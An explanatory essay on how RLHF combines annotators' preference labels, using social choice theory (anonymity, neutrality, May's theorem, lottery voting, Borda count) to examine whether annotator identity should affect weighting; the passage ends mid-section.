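# Using annotator identity when combining human feedback to train AI

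## How annotators' choices become training data, and what counts as identity

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Companies use it mostly on the large language models behind chatbots. A developer shows someone two answers to the same request, asks which is better, and repeats this many thousands of times with many people. Training then makes the model more likely to give the sort of answer people picked. These people are called annotators (also raters, labellers or evaluators), and each recorded choice is a label. Developers have found annotators through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, the freelancing site Upwork and contractors such as Scale AI, according to Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Mishra (2023) reports in *AI Alignment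 and Social Choice* that about half of the annotators OpenAI used were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals.

Annotators disagree about taste, politics, and how much caution a medical answer needs, and sometimes only because one of them read carelessly. Training a single model on their conflicting labels means combining them into one standard of what a good answer is. Some rule determines how they are combined, whether or not anybody chose it on purpose. The question is whether that rule may depend on who gave each label. Voting theorists have long asked the same question about ballots, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

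### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It begins with a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (roughly, the next word) across a huge body of text. Developers first fine-tune this model on example answers that people wrote. But good examples are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is often no single right answer. Comparing two answers is easier than writing one, so the next stage uses comparisons.

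Liu and colleagues use a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the reader should check a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. In its simplest form, the label consists of the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$.

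From a large pile of these, developers fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score. In practice they often take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach one that produces a single number. They also need an assumption that links scores to choices, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

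Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The chance that someone prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the model means finding the reward function that makes the collected labels most probable, by maximising a sum with one term per label. Since only gaps enter the formula, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, so a reward of zero has no special meaning.

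In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers that score highly more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to its fine-tuned starting point, because if it drifts too far it tends to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the annotators' labels, without a separate reward model. It expresses the difference in reward between two answers in terms of how far the policy has shifted its probability for each one from the starting point.

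Neither route uses the annotator's identity. Each data point consists of a prompt, a winning response and a losing one, and the fit treats them all as draws from one shared set of preferences. Fitting one reward model or policy to all the labels together, without using who gave them, is called pooled training. Conitzer and colleagues point out that when annotators do differ, the fit still aggregates their preferences, but implicitly and in a way that is hard to inspect. Unlike most votes, pooled training also gives more weight to people who submit more labels, since someone who supplies ten times as many as a colleague contributes ten times as many terms to the sum being optimized.

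The comparison with voting is loose in other ways too. In a textbook election, every voter ranks the same short list and one candidate wins. Dai and Fleisig (2024) observe in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that each annotator sees a small sample from an unlimited space of prompts and answers, that any given answer reaches only a few annotators, and that the output is a scoring function that must also cover answers nobody has looked at. An annotator's "ballot" is best thought of as everything that person labelled, so two ballots may have no questions in common.

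### What a rule can know about the source of a label

"Identity" covers a good deal more than a name. A developer might record any of the following:

1. Nothing. Each label stands alone, as in the triples above.
2. That two labels share a source. An arbitrary code shows that one annotator gave these forty labels and reveals nothing else about that annotator. Such labels are linked labels.
3. A record of accuracy. The developer has checked the annotator's past labels, against questions with known answers or against other people's labels, and has an estimate of how often this person is right.
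4. Credentials, such as a medical degree or fluency in Swahili.
5. Group membership: country, age, sex, religion, party.
6. A full personal profile, with enough traits and past choices in it to predict what this individual will pick next.

A level of identity information does not always include the levels below it. For example, a label can carry a country tag but no personal code. A rule can then compare countries, but it cannot determine whether the Kenyan labels came from one person or thirty. A credential does not prove that an annotator is accurate, though people often use it as a stand-in for accuracy.

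Statisticians have built models for most of these levels of identity, and Liu and colleagues review them. The simplest gives each annotator a reliability number $\beta$ that multiplies the reward gap, so the chance of preferring $y_w$ becomes $\sigma(\beta(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)))$. With a gap of 1, an annotator with $\beta = 3$ picks the better answer 95% of the time, while one with $\beta = 0.2$ picks it 55% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Some versions let $\beta$ vary with the type of prompt, since a person can be reliable on code and unreliable on law. Others estimate $\beta$ from background information, including demographic traits.

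All of these assume a single reward function $r$ that annotators perceive with differing accuracy, so they cannot represent two careful people who want different things. Personalised reward models drop that assumption. Liu and colleagues describe one in which the reward is $v^\top \Theta\, \phi(x,y)$, where $v$ holds information about the annotator, $\phi(x,y)$ holds features of the answer, and the matrix $\Theta$ captures how the two interact. Two annotators with different $v$ can then rank the same pair in opposite orders without either being wrong. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a similar model, which predicts a person's rating from the prompt, the answer and the person's features, followed by an explicit step that combines the predicted ratings. They note that if the developer omits the person's features, the model reduces to the ordinary reward model.

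Choosing a model therefore means making an assumption about why annotators disagree. A developer who uses nationality to estimate $\beta$ assumes that people from some countries see the common standard less clearly, while one who includes it in $v$ assumes that standards differ between countries. These assumptions need quite different justifications.

### Anonymity and neutrality

When $n$ annotators choose between two answers to a question, annotator $i$'s vote $v_i$ is $1$ for the first answer, $-1$ for the second and $0$ for no preference. A rule $f$ turns the list of votes into a result: $1$, $-1$, or $0$ for a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines the two conditions in this notation roughly as follows.

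Anonymity: for every permutation $\pi$ of the annotators,

$$f(v_1, \dots, v_n) = f(v_{\pi(1)}, \dots, v_{\pi(n)}).$$

Neutrality: reversing every vote reverses the result,

$$f(-v_1, \dots, -v_n) = -f(v_1, \dots, v_n).$$

The idea carries over to more than two options. In *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, Holliday and Pacuit (2023) call a voting rule anonymous if permuting the voters leaves the winners unchanged, and neutral if permuting the options on every ballot permutes the winners in the same way.

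Anonymity concerns how a rule treats annotators. Neutrality, in the formal sense, concerns how it treats the options, though people sometimes call a rule "neutral" when they mean that it favours no annotator, and even specialists are not wholly consistent. A neutral rule can still heavily favour one person. Suppose a rule decides by the sign of $w_1v_1 + \dots + w_nv_n$, with a doctor's weight set at five and everyone else's at one. Reversing all the votes reverses the sign, so the rule is neutral. It is not anonymous, because the result can change when the doctor and a layperson swap votes.

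Weights that depend on the topic can violate full neutrality. Suppose a doctor's vote counts three times on medical questions and once on poems, while two other annotators' votes always count once. On a medical question, the doctor prefers the first answer and the other two prefer the second, so the sum is $3 - 2 = 1$ and the first answer wins. If the three vote the same way on a question about a poem, the sum is $1 - 2 = -1$ and the second answer wins. Under full neutrality, the answers to all questions form one set of options, and permuting the options in the votes must permute the result in the same way. One such permutation maps the medical pair onto the poem pair, so the first answer would have to win on both questions or lose on both.

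Topic weights breach neutrality only mildly. The two answers to any single question still compete on equal terms, and a defender of topic weights can reasonably ask for neutrality only within a topic. But someone has to sort the questions by topic, and the sorting affects which answer wins. For example, whoever classifies a question about fasting during pregnancy in Ramadan as medical or religious decides whose vote counts for more. A rule that is neutral across questions can use one procedure for all of them, so nobody has to classify them.

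Whether reliability weights violate anonymity depends on what counts as a ballot. They do if a ballot is one vote on one question, but some do not if a ballot is everything a person labelled. For example, a rule might weight each annotator by the share of test questions they got right, with the test questions mixed in among their other labels. If two annotators swapped their entire ballots, the weights would move with the labels and the trained model would be the same. Such a rule requires only a record of which labels came from the same person. Weights based on a medical degree, nationality or track record from an earlier job violate anonymity under either definition, because these attributes stay with the annotator when ballots are swapped.

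### May's theorem

The classic result about anonymity is a theorem of the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that for a choice between two options exactly one rule meets four conditions, and that rule is majority voting. The conditions are:

- universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes;
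- anonymity;
- neutrality;
- positive responsiveness: if the result is a tie or a win for one option, and some voters shift toward that option while nobody else moves, that option wins.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the numbers are equal, reversing every vote leaves them equal, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse. Only a tie satisfies both conditions, so equal numbers give a tie. If one abstainer then votes for the first option, positive responsiveness breaks the tie in its favour, and any further votes for it keep it winning. Every profile in which the first option has more votes can be built this way from a tied one, so the first option wins whenever it has more votes. By neutrality, the same is true of the second option.

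The theorem assumes anonymity, so it can't serve as an argument for it. It does show that any rule for choosing between two answers, other than a head-count, gives up at least one of the theorem's conditions, and developers can identify which. Counting one annotator's vote twice gives up anonymity but keeps the other three conditions. A default in favour of one option gives up neutrality, as the presumption of innocence does in a jury trial. Requiring two-thirds of annotators to approve a borderline answer before training on it as acceptable would also give up neutrality, without using the annotators' identities.

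With more than two options, the theorem gives much less guidance. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third method, Ranked Pairs, uses the head-to-head majorities, which here form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). It discards the narrowest majority and elects B. All three methods are anonymous, meaning they ignore who cast each vote, but they elect different winners, so requiring anonymity leaves most of the rule's design open.

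May treated "anonymity" and "equality" as two names for one condition. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2021) shows that they differ, using an example with nine voters in three counties: voters 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9. Each county chooses a side by majority, and a majority of counties decides. If voters 1 to 5 back policy A and voters 6 to 9 back policy B, A carries two counties and wins. If voters 5 and 9 then swap votes, A still leads five to four overall, but B carries two counties and wins. The rule isn't anonymous, because the result depends on which voters cast which votes. Yet no voter holds a special position, because for any two voters, some reshuffling of the electorate puts one in the other's place and leaves every result unchanged.

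A developer can use group labels and still treat annotators equally in one sense. If it sorted them into national panels of the same size and gave each panel one vote, every annotator would have the same role. If the panels differed in size, members of the smaller ones would have more say. Even with equal panels, a minority can win. With nine annotators in three panels of three, four can decide the result by casting two votes in each of two panels. With many large panels, a little over a quarter of the annotators can.

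Ruling out a dictator is far too weak a condition to secure equality among annotators, because it permits nearly every weighting scheme. The condition comes from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that with three or more options, a short list of reasonable conditions cannot all hold unless one voter is a dictator. Mishra, who applies the theorem to RLHF, remarks that a process in which two annotators held all the power would satisfy the no-dictator condition but still be undemocratic. In his view, a truly democratic procedure must give every annotator the same weight.

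### Information that a rule may not use

In *On Weights and Measures*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) described all these conditions as ways of making certain kinds of information "inadmissible". Each condition requires the judgment to stay the same when that information changes, so the judgment cannot depend on it. Social choice theorists call these informational constraints. Anonymity, for example, requires the result to stay the same if annotators swap their feedback with one another, so the rule cannot use information about who gave which feedback.

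A developer can keep annotators' full profiles for pay and quality checks without using them in training, just as the clerk in a roll-call vote records every name but counts the votes without regard to who cast them. Deleting the profiles goes further, because nobody who later uses the data can consult them, even just to check whether the model suits one group worse than another.

Every procedure for combining preferences ignores some information. Sen's *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* gives the example of majority voting, which does not directly use the voters' social standing, their wealth, or how strongly they feel. Excluding strength of feeling is one of a family of constraints on the use of utilities, the numbers that stand for how much each person values each option. Suppose Ana values the first answer 3 points more than the second, and Ben values the second 2 points more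 than the first. Adding their utilities favours the first answer. If Ben's utilities are instead written in units half the size, his 2 becomes a 4, and adding favours the second. If nothing fixes Ben's units relative to Ana's, the two descriptions contain the same information, and a rule that reaches different verdicts on them is responding only to the choice of units.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes which comparisons between people each rule requires. Adding up utilities requires a unit of utility to mean the same for everyone. Judging an option by its worst-off person requires comparable levels of utility, so that it makes sense to say Ben is worse off than Ana. If either kind of comparison is allowed, some non-dictatorial rules satisfy the rest of Arrow's conditions.

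A developer who wants the highest average reward, meaning the mean over people of how much each values an answer, needs units that are comparable between people. One who wants a welfare floor, a limit on how badly any person or group may fare, needs comparable levels, or at least a point on each person's scale that counts as too low. Paired comparisons alone supply neither. Bradley–Terry rewards have no zero, so they can't be used to compare levels, and their unit depends on the randomness in a person's choices. A developer who fits a separate reward function to each annotator and averages them is therefore assuming that a reward gap which makes Ana choose one answer 73% of the time matters as much to her as a gap with the same effect on Ben matters to him. That may be true, but if Ben is just a more careful reader, a smaller difference in value could produce the same 73%. Better records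 of who the annotators are would not settle this, because the question is how to measure preferences, and identity is separate data.

"Neutrality" also has an additional meaning in this literature. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, refers to a "strong neutrality" or "welfarism" result, which he traces to Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers and to Sen, both in 1977. Under strong neutrality, the ranking of two options depends only on the utilities that people get from them. This still allows a rule to take identity into account. For example, a sum that counts one person's utility twice depends only on utilities, so excluding it requires anonymity as well.

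Conitzer and colleagues briefly discuss whether AI training should follow anonymity, the democratic norm that a voting rule should not favour some voters over others. This norm rules out dictatorship and every kind of weighted voting. They suggest two reasons a developer might depart from it. Some annotators have more experience or better ratings than others, and economists have worked out weighted majority rules for such cases. Some annotators also influence one another, so their labels are not really independent. A hospital choosing among diagnoses would readily accept both reasons, while an electoral commission would reject them. Conitzer and colleagues do not say which of the two an AI developer resembles, and they leave open whether the democratic norms that govern voting apply to AI training at all.

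## The case for ignoring who the annotator is

Philosophers who defend equal votes supply most of the reasons for counting every annotator alike. *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano, 2011) argues that because people disagree about justice, they also disagree about what treating each other as equals requires, so almost any policy will look unfair to someone. They can still settle the matter by a method that lets each person see that they count as an equal, and Christiano argues that an equal say is such a method. In the central passage of *The Constitution of Equality*, reproduced in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, he adds that everyone can admit to being fallible and biased when thinking about justice and their own interests. Anyone who proposed giving some people more say would be relying on a judgment with the same weakness. *Democracy and Disagreement*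 (Eisgruber, 2002) quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who sees equal weight for votes as "a way of respecting persons" as well as a practical way to get a group to act together.

Suppose annotators disagree about whether a chatbot should write a satire of a religion. If every label counts once, the annotators who are outvoted have still been treated the same as everyone else. If the developer had halved the weight of their labels because of their schooling or nationality, they could complain about the procedure as well as the result. Equal weighting is also easy for anyone to understand, whereas a weight of 0.83 from a statistical model is hard to explain to the person who received it.

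*Political Equality* (Christiano, 1990) uses an example from the philosopher Brian Barry to show why anonymity captures this kind of equality. Five passengers in a train compartment vote on whether to allow smoking. The outcome is unequal, since some get their way and others don't, so any equality must lie in the procedure. With one vote each, only the number of passengers on each side matters. But if passenger A has two votes, A and B together tie with the other three, while B and C together lose. The result now depends on who voted for what, and A has an advantage over the others.

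### Ranking people, and choosing the weights

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for unequal votes in *Considerations on Representative Government*. Mill thought everyone should have a vote, but that the wiser person's judgment is worth more, and that a constitution that counts the two equally implies something false. He conceded that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, so he proposed going by occupation and education. Foremen would get more votes than labourers, and bankers more than tradesmen. Members of the liberal professions and university graduates would also get extra votes, and even the poorest citizen could qualify through a voluntary examination. Mill would never have given the privileged enough votes to outweigh everyone else.

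David Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy*, accepts that a well-educated population tends to govern itself more wisely, but rejects giving educated people extra votes. His premise is that political power needs a justification that nobody can reasonably reject. Educated people may differ from others in ways that cancel the benefit of their education. Even if a government corrected for race, class and gender, someone might still suspect that the group with extra votes contains more racists than the general population, or has some harmful trait that nobody has thought to measure. Estlund thinks such suspicions are reasonable enough to block the scheme, even if they are mistaken. The same argument applies to giving extra votes to rural people or victims of injustice on the grounds that they have special insight.

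Estlund says that none of this proves votes should be equal, and he doubts that equal voting is the right ideal. The positive case for equal votes has to rest on fairness or respect, as it does in Christiano and Waldron. The argument is also weaker when a developer can test people directly. If annotators answer drug-dose questions with known answers, their scores reflect everything about them that affects their accuracy on such questions, including traits nobody has thought of. Estlund's objection to ranking people still applies in full to the religious satire, because it has no answer key.

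Equal counting also leaves a developer less room to choose weights that favour its own view. Mill recommended extra votes for the educated partly because he hoped they would protect the educated from laws that the uneducated might pass in their own interest, and anyone who sets weights can likewise have results in mind. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) works out how much room there is in a simplified model of training. A developer that can set each annotator's weight separately for each question can produce any set of preferences that falls, on every question, between those of the most opposed annotators. At most one set of preferences reproduces the annotators' combined choices exactly if they must all have the same weight on every question.

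A developer who counts all annotators equally still decides whom to hire. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that in ordinary pooled training, the choice of who enters the labelling pool already sets people's weights. A company that wants cautious answers can recruit cautious people and then count them all equally. This is cruder than adjusting weights question by question, but it may be harder to notice because there is no list of weights to inspect.

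The equality argument also requires roughly equal stakes, which annotators may not have. Christiano holds that equal votes are inherently just under this condition, which citizens meet when they share laws, courts and schools. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, gives the example of a decision that affects women more than men. If people's say should match their stakes, a just procedure would give women more influence. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, raise the same doubt about AI systems, which affect some people much more than others. For example, an annotator may spend a week labeling answers about dialysis and never think about the subject again. The patients who later rely on those answers have no say in the labels, even if every annotator's labels count equally.

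### Drawing an annotator at random

Pooled training looks like the obvious way to count everyone equally, since it never uses anyone's identity. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, everyone fares as well on average under the pooled model as they would if the system answered each query by picking a random annotator and following that person's choice.

A query $z$ here is a prompt with two possible answers. A list of numerical features describes each answer, and $\alpha_z$ is the first answer's features minus the second's. Person $n$ has a list $\theta_n$ of how much they value each feature, so they value the first answer more than the second by $\alpha_z^\top\theta_n$. The model has a list $\theta$ of its own and gives the first answer with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Person $n$'s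 welfare, compared with choosing answers by coin flip, is

$$U_n(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[(\alpha_z^\top\theta_n)\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta) - \tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_z$ means the average over queries. If Ana values the first answer 2 more than the second, and the model gives the first answer 75% of the time, Ana gains $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$ on that query.

The proof has three steps.

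1. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels on query $z$ that favour the first answer. Pooled training looks for the $\theta$ that makes all the labels most probable, which means minimising the average over queries of $-\mu_z\log\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta) - (1-\mu_z)\log\big(1-\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)\big)$. Annotators enter this expression only through $\mu_z$.

2. At the best fit, written $\hat\theta$, the slope of that average is zero. Differentiating gives
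$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\mu_z - \sigma(\alpha_z^\top\hat\theta)\big)\,\alpha_z\Big] = 0.$$
The gaps between the annotators' shares and the model's probabilities therefore cancel out, once each is multiplied by the features at stake.

3. Multiply both sides by any person's $\theta_n$, move the model's term across, and subtract the coin-flip baseline from both sides:
$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[(\alpha_z^\top\theta_n)\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\hat\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[(\alpha_z^\top\theta_n)\big(\mu_z-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

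The left side is person $n$'s welfare under the pooled model. The right side is their welfare under a system that gives the first answer with probability $\mu_z$. A system does this if it picks one of the query's annotators at random, with probability proportional to how many of the query's labels they gave, and follows their choice. The proof doesn't require person $n$ to be an annotator, so a user who never labelled anything also fares as if a random annotator had chosen for them.

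The two systems can behave differently on individual queries. Suppose two equally common queries have the same feature difference but were labelled by different people, and the first answer won 90% of the labels on one and 50% on the other. Because the feature difference is the same, the pooled model gives the first answer 70% of the time on both. The random draw gives it 90% of the time on one and 50% on the other. Someone who values the first answer by the same amount on both queries does equally well under either system.

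The result needs each of its assumptions. People's preferences must be weighted sums of the same features that the model uses. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that a developer can always add features, but the result is not reliable for anything people care about that the features leave out. Each query must also come up as often in training as in use, or the averages in steps 2 and 3 are taken over different mixes of queries. If annotators mostly labelled programming questions, the result gives no guarantee for users who mostly ask about their health. The fit must reach its optimum without a penalty on large values of $\theta$, and the finished model must choose between answers with the fitted probabilities.

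That last assumption matters a lot to minorities. If a question splits annotators 80 to 20 and users split the same way, the random draw gives people in the majority the answer they prefer 80% of the time and people in the minority 20% of the time, for an average of 68%. If the developer instead makes the model always give the higher-scoring answer, the average rises to 80%, but people in the minority never get the answer they prefer.

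Saunders had defended the random draw as a way of running a democracy, under the name lottery voting. Everyone votes, and one vote picked at random decides the outcome. Voters have equal chances of deciding the outcome but not of getting their way, since an option's chance of winning is its share of the votes. Saunders finds lottery voting attractive mainly in places with a permanent minority, which can lose every decision under majority rule. A lottery with equal chances also satisfies the egalitarian arguments above, so they don't by themselves favour majority rule, even though May's theorem singles it out for a choice between two options.

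The lottery can waste a lot of value. Suppose nine people each value the first answer by 1 unit more than the second, one person values the second by 10 units more, and everyone chooses the answer they value more. Always giving the second answer would produce the most total value, because $10$ exceeds $9$. The lottery gives the first answer 90% of the time, so it does worse than a coin flip. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from this kind of lottery has no limit, whatever chance each annotator has of being drawn.

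They fitted a set of preferences to each person from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, then calculated how each person would fare under different rules. Such extreme patterns did not arise in these data, and the lottery lost only a limited part of the best achievable total. Still, among 2,387 annotators of chatbot answers, the pooled model, the lottery and even the model with the highest average reward would each have left some worse off than coin flips. These figures come from a summary of each answer in fifteen features, so they illustrate how the rules divide gains and losses but can't measure how satisfied real users would be.

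### Equal labels and equal people

The random draw picks among labels, so a person who gave more labels is more likely to be chosen. Suppose three annotators label the same mix of queries and give 80, 10 and 10 labels. On a question where the first annotator prefers answer A and the other two prefer B, the pooled model gives A 80% of the time. If each person had an equal chance of being chosen, A would come up a third of the time, and under majority rule it would never come up. Saunders remarks that lottery voting can give someone more influence simply by giving them more votes, and pooled training does this for annotators who label more.

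An annotator's influence also depends on which queries they label. If the first annotator had labelled only programming queries and the other two only political ones, the first would in effect decide all the programming questions and none of the political ones. An overall figure of 80% would then be wrong for both topics.

A developer can give the three annotators an equal say by dividing each label's weight by the number of labels its author gave. Eighty labels at 1/80 add up to one, and so do ten labels at 1/10. The developer needs to know which labels came from the same person, but not that person's name. Capping everyone at ten labels would also work, but the developer must still link labels during collection to enforce the cap, even if it deletes the codes afterwards. So a developer that can't tell annotators apart at any stage can't give them an equal say, unless it happens to receive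 the same number of labels from each.

Equalising annotators' influence also magnifies some mistakes. Each label from the second and third annotators now counts eight times as much as one from the first, so a careless one does eight times the damage. That may be acceptable on political questions, where the aim is to give everyone an equal say. On programming questions, few people would think it unfair for the annotator who did most of the work to have the most influence.

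Pooled training is still anonymous. If the first and second annotators swap everything they submitted, the pool contains the same hundred labels and produces the same model, even though the second annotator now has 80% of the influence. The formal condition allows any inequality that moves with the ballots when annotators swap them, so whether a method is anonymous depends heavily on what counts as part of the ballot.

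### What may go on the ballot

In ordinary elections a ballot holds only a choice, but the model that Conitzer and colleagues sketch also takes in the annotator's personal features. Suppose each ballot is a pair $(a_i, v_i)$, where $a_i$ records the annotator's attributes and $v_i$ is a vote of $1$ or $-1$. The rule takes the sign of

$$w(a_1)v_1 + \dots + w(a_n)v_n,$$

with $w = 2$ for doctors and $w = 1$ for everyone else. Ana, a doctor, votes for the first answer, and Ben and Carla, who are not doctors, vote for the second. The sum is $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$, a tie. If Ana and Ben swap only their votes, the sum becomes $-2 + 1 - 1 = -2$ and the second answer wins, so the rule breaks anonymity. If they swap their whole ballots, the word "doctor" moves with the vote. The sum has the same terms in a different order, the result is still a tie, and the rule passes.

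The same trick works for facts other than being a doctor. If the ballot also carries a name, even the rule "follow the ballot marked Ana" passes the test, because the name moves with the ballot. Anonymity in this wide sense excludes nothing. It restricts a developer only once somebody has decided which facts about a person may count, and the dispute is over that decision, which the formal condition can't settle.

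The philosophers' arguments suggest tests for which annotator features should count, but the tests conflict. Mill would allow a feature to count if the people it disadvantages can understand why it matters and anyone can earn it by proving their ability. Property fails that test, as Mill insisted, and so does nationality, while a medical degree comes closer to passing. Estlund's argument is stricter and would exclude the degree too, at least on contested questions, because someone could reasonably suspect that doctors share a professional bias. If stakes justify extra say, as Saunders allows they might, a developer could give more weight to pregnant women's labels on questions about pregnancy, whatever their education. None of these tests supports giving people more weight because they had time to give more labels, as pooled training does by default.

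A system is also anonymous if it ignores everyone's preferences. Bachmann and colleagues describe an AI system as a function $f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n)$ of an input $X$ and the stated preferences $P_i$ of the people with an interest in its behaviour. If the output depends only on $X$, swapping the preferences doesn't change it. A company that discarded its annotators' labels and trained on its own rulebook would therefore treat them all equally in this sense.

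Bachmann and colleagues therefore look for conditions that guarantee people some influence. The first, participation, requires that stating your preferences never leaves you with a worse outcome than staying silent. This protects people from a system that uses their answers against them, but a system that ignores everyone also satisfies it, because speaking up makes no difference. Their unanimity condition is a better guarantee of influence. It forbids the system from giving an answer when everyone prefers another available one, and the company with the rulebook will eventually violate it. The random draw satisfies unanimity if annotators always choose the answer they value more, because any annotator the system drew would make the same choice. Pooled training does not always satisfy it, because the pooled model matches the draw only in average welfare and can sometimes give an answer that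 everyone rejects.

Even together, anonymity and unanimity don't guarantee annotators much influence. A developer could follow its annotators whenever they all agree and use its own preferred answer otherwise. That rule treats the annotators identically and never overrides a unanimous judgment. But with thousands of annotators, somebody nearly always dissents, so the developer would decide nearly every question.

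## What anonymous labels cannot reveal

If a developer removes annotators' identities from the labels, the data for a pair of answers shows only how many labels went to each. The developer can use these totals to count votes, but not to work out how much people value the two answers on average. An even split looks the same whether two groups firmly disagree or nobody cares much either way. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because it only measures the same shares more precisely.

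### Pooled training as a Borda count

Suppose a developer shows annotators every pair of answers to a prompt equally often, collects as many labels as it likes, and lets the reward model give each answer whatever score fits best. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the model then ranks the answers by Borda count, the points-based voting rule. With labels, the count for an answer $a$ is the average share of labels it wins against all $m$ answers:

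$$B(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} p(a,b),$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$, and $p(a,a)$ counts as one half.

The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in any answer's score $r(a)$ no longer makes the labels more probable. Setting that slope to zero gives

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b) = m\,B(a).$$

The left side is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for the rewards implied by a model trained with DPO.

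Borda count can disagree with both average reward and majority rule. Suppose three annotators value answers A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0, two others value them at 0, 2 and 1, and everyone chooses the answer they value more. A has the highest average (6, against 3.8 for B and 0.4 for C), and three of the five annotators prefer it to each of the other answers. But all five prefer B to C, which gives B a higher Borda count than A (0.63 against 0.57), so pooled training scores B highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist even when the majority agrees with the average on every pair.

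Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooled training can miss how strongly people feel. Each person's contribution to an answer's Borda count is the answer's percentile in that person's own ranking, which cannot go above 100 however much the person needs the answer. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot serves customers mostly from high-income families, who would slightly rather read something other than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the low-income minority, the same information may decide whether they can afford college. Showing it is better on average, but because of that cap, a model trained on the pooled feedback learns to leave it out. The researchers don't think this is always a fault, since a model that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

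Borda count and average reward do put the answers in the same order in one broad case, when people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each, with some mild conditions on its shape. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting these conditions, but disagreement over the Pell Grant doesn't, because it is concentrated on one answer. In either case, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out, reward-model training amounts to a Borda vote, even when designers mean to take no position on how to combine preferences.

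### How a third answer can decide between two others

Average reward depends only on people and answers. Borda count also depends on which answers the developer chooses to compare. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people, where a type is a group who share the same rewards:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
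| Answer 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. Answer 2 beats answer 1 with 50.2% of the labels. Against answer 3, answer 1 wins 57.5% of the labels and answer 2 wins only 52.0%, so comparisons with answer 3 help answer 1 more. Suppose the developer samples answers 1 and 2 equally often. If answer 3 makes up 2% of the sample, pooled training ranks answer 2 above answer 1, as the average does, but at 4% it reverses that order. The order switches at about 3.7%, even with unlimited data.

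The ranking also depends on how consistently annotators choose. When all three answers are sampled equally, answer 1 ranks first. If the same annotators chose more erratically, so that each reward gap had half its usual effect on their choices, answer 2 would overtake answer 1, even though nobody's values had changed.

To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much each political group valued each option. Changing how often each option was compared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to alter the ranking. In the other four-fifths of questions, no such change made a difference. These calculations used survey options, not trained chatbots, but developers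 also choose which answers to compare, often by sampling them from their own model. That choice can decide close contests between groups even if the labels and weights stay the same.

### Opposite averages from the same labels

Fitting the labels differently would not solve the problem, because the labels lack the necessary information. In two hypothetical worlds, annotators choose between answers X and Y, again following the Bradley–Terry model. A positive reward gap means that a person values X more than Y.

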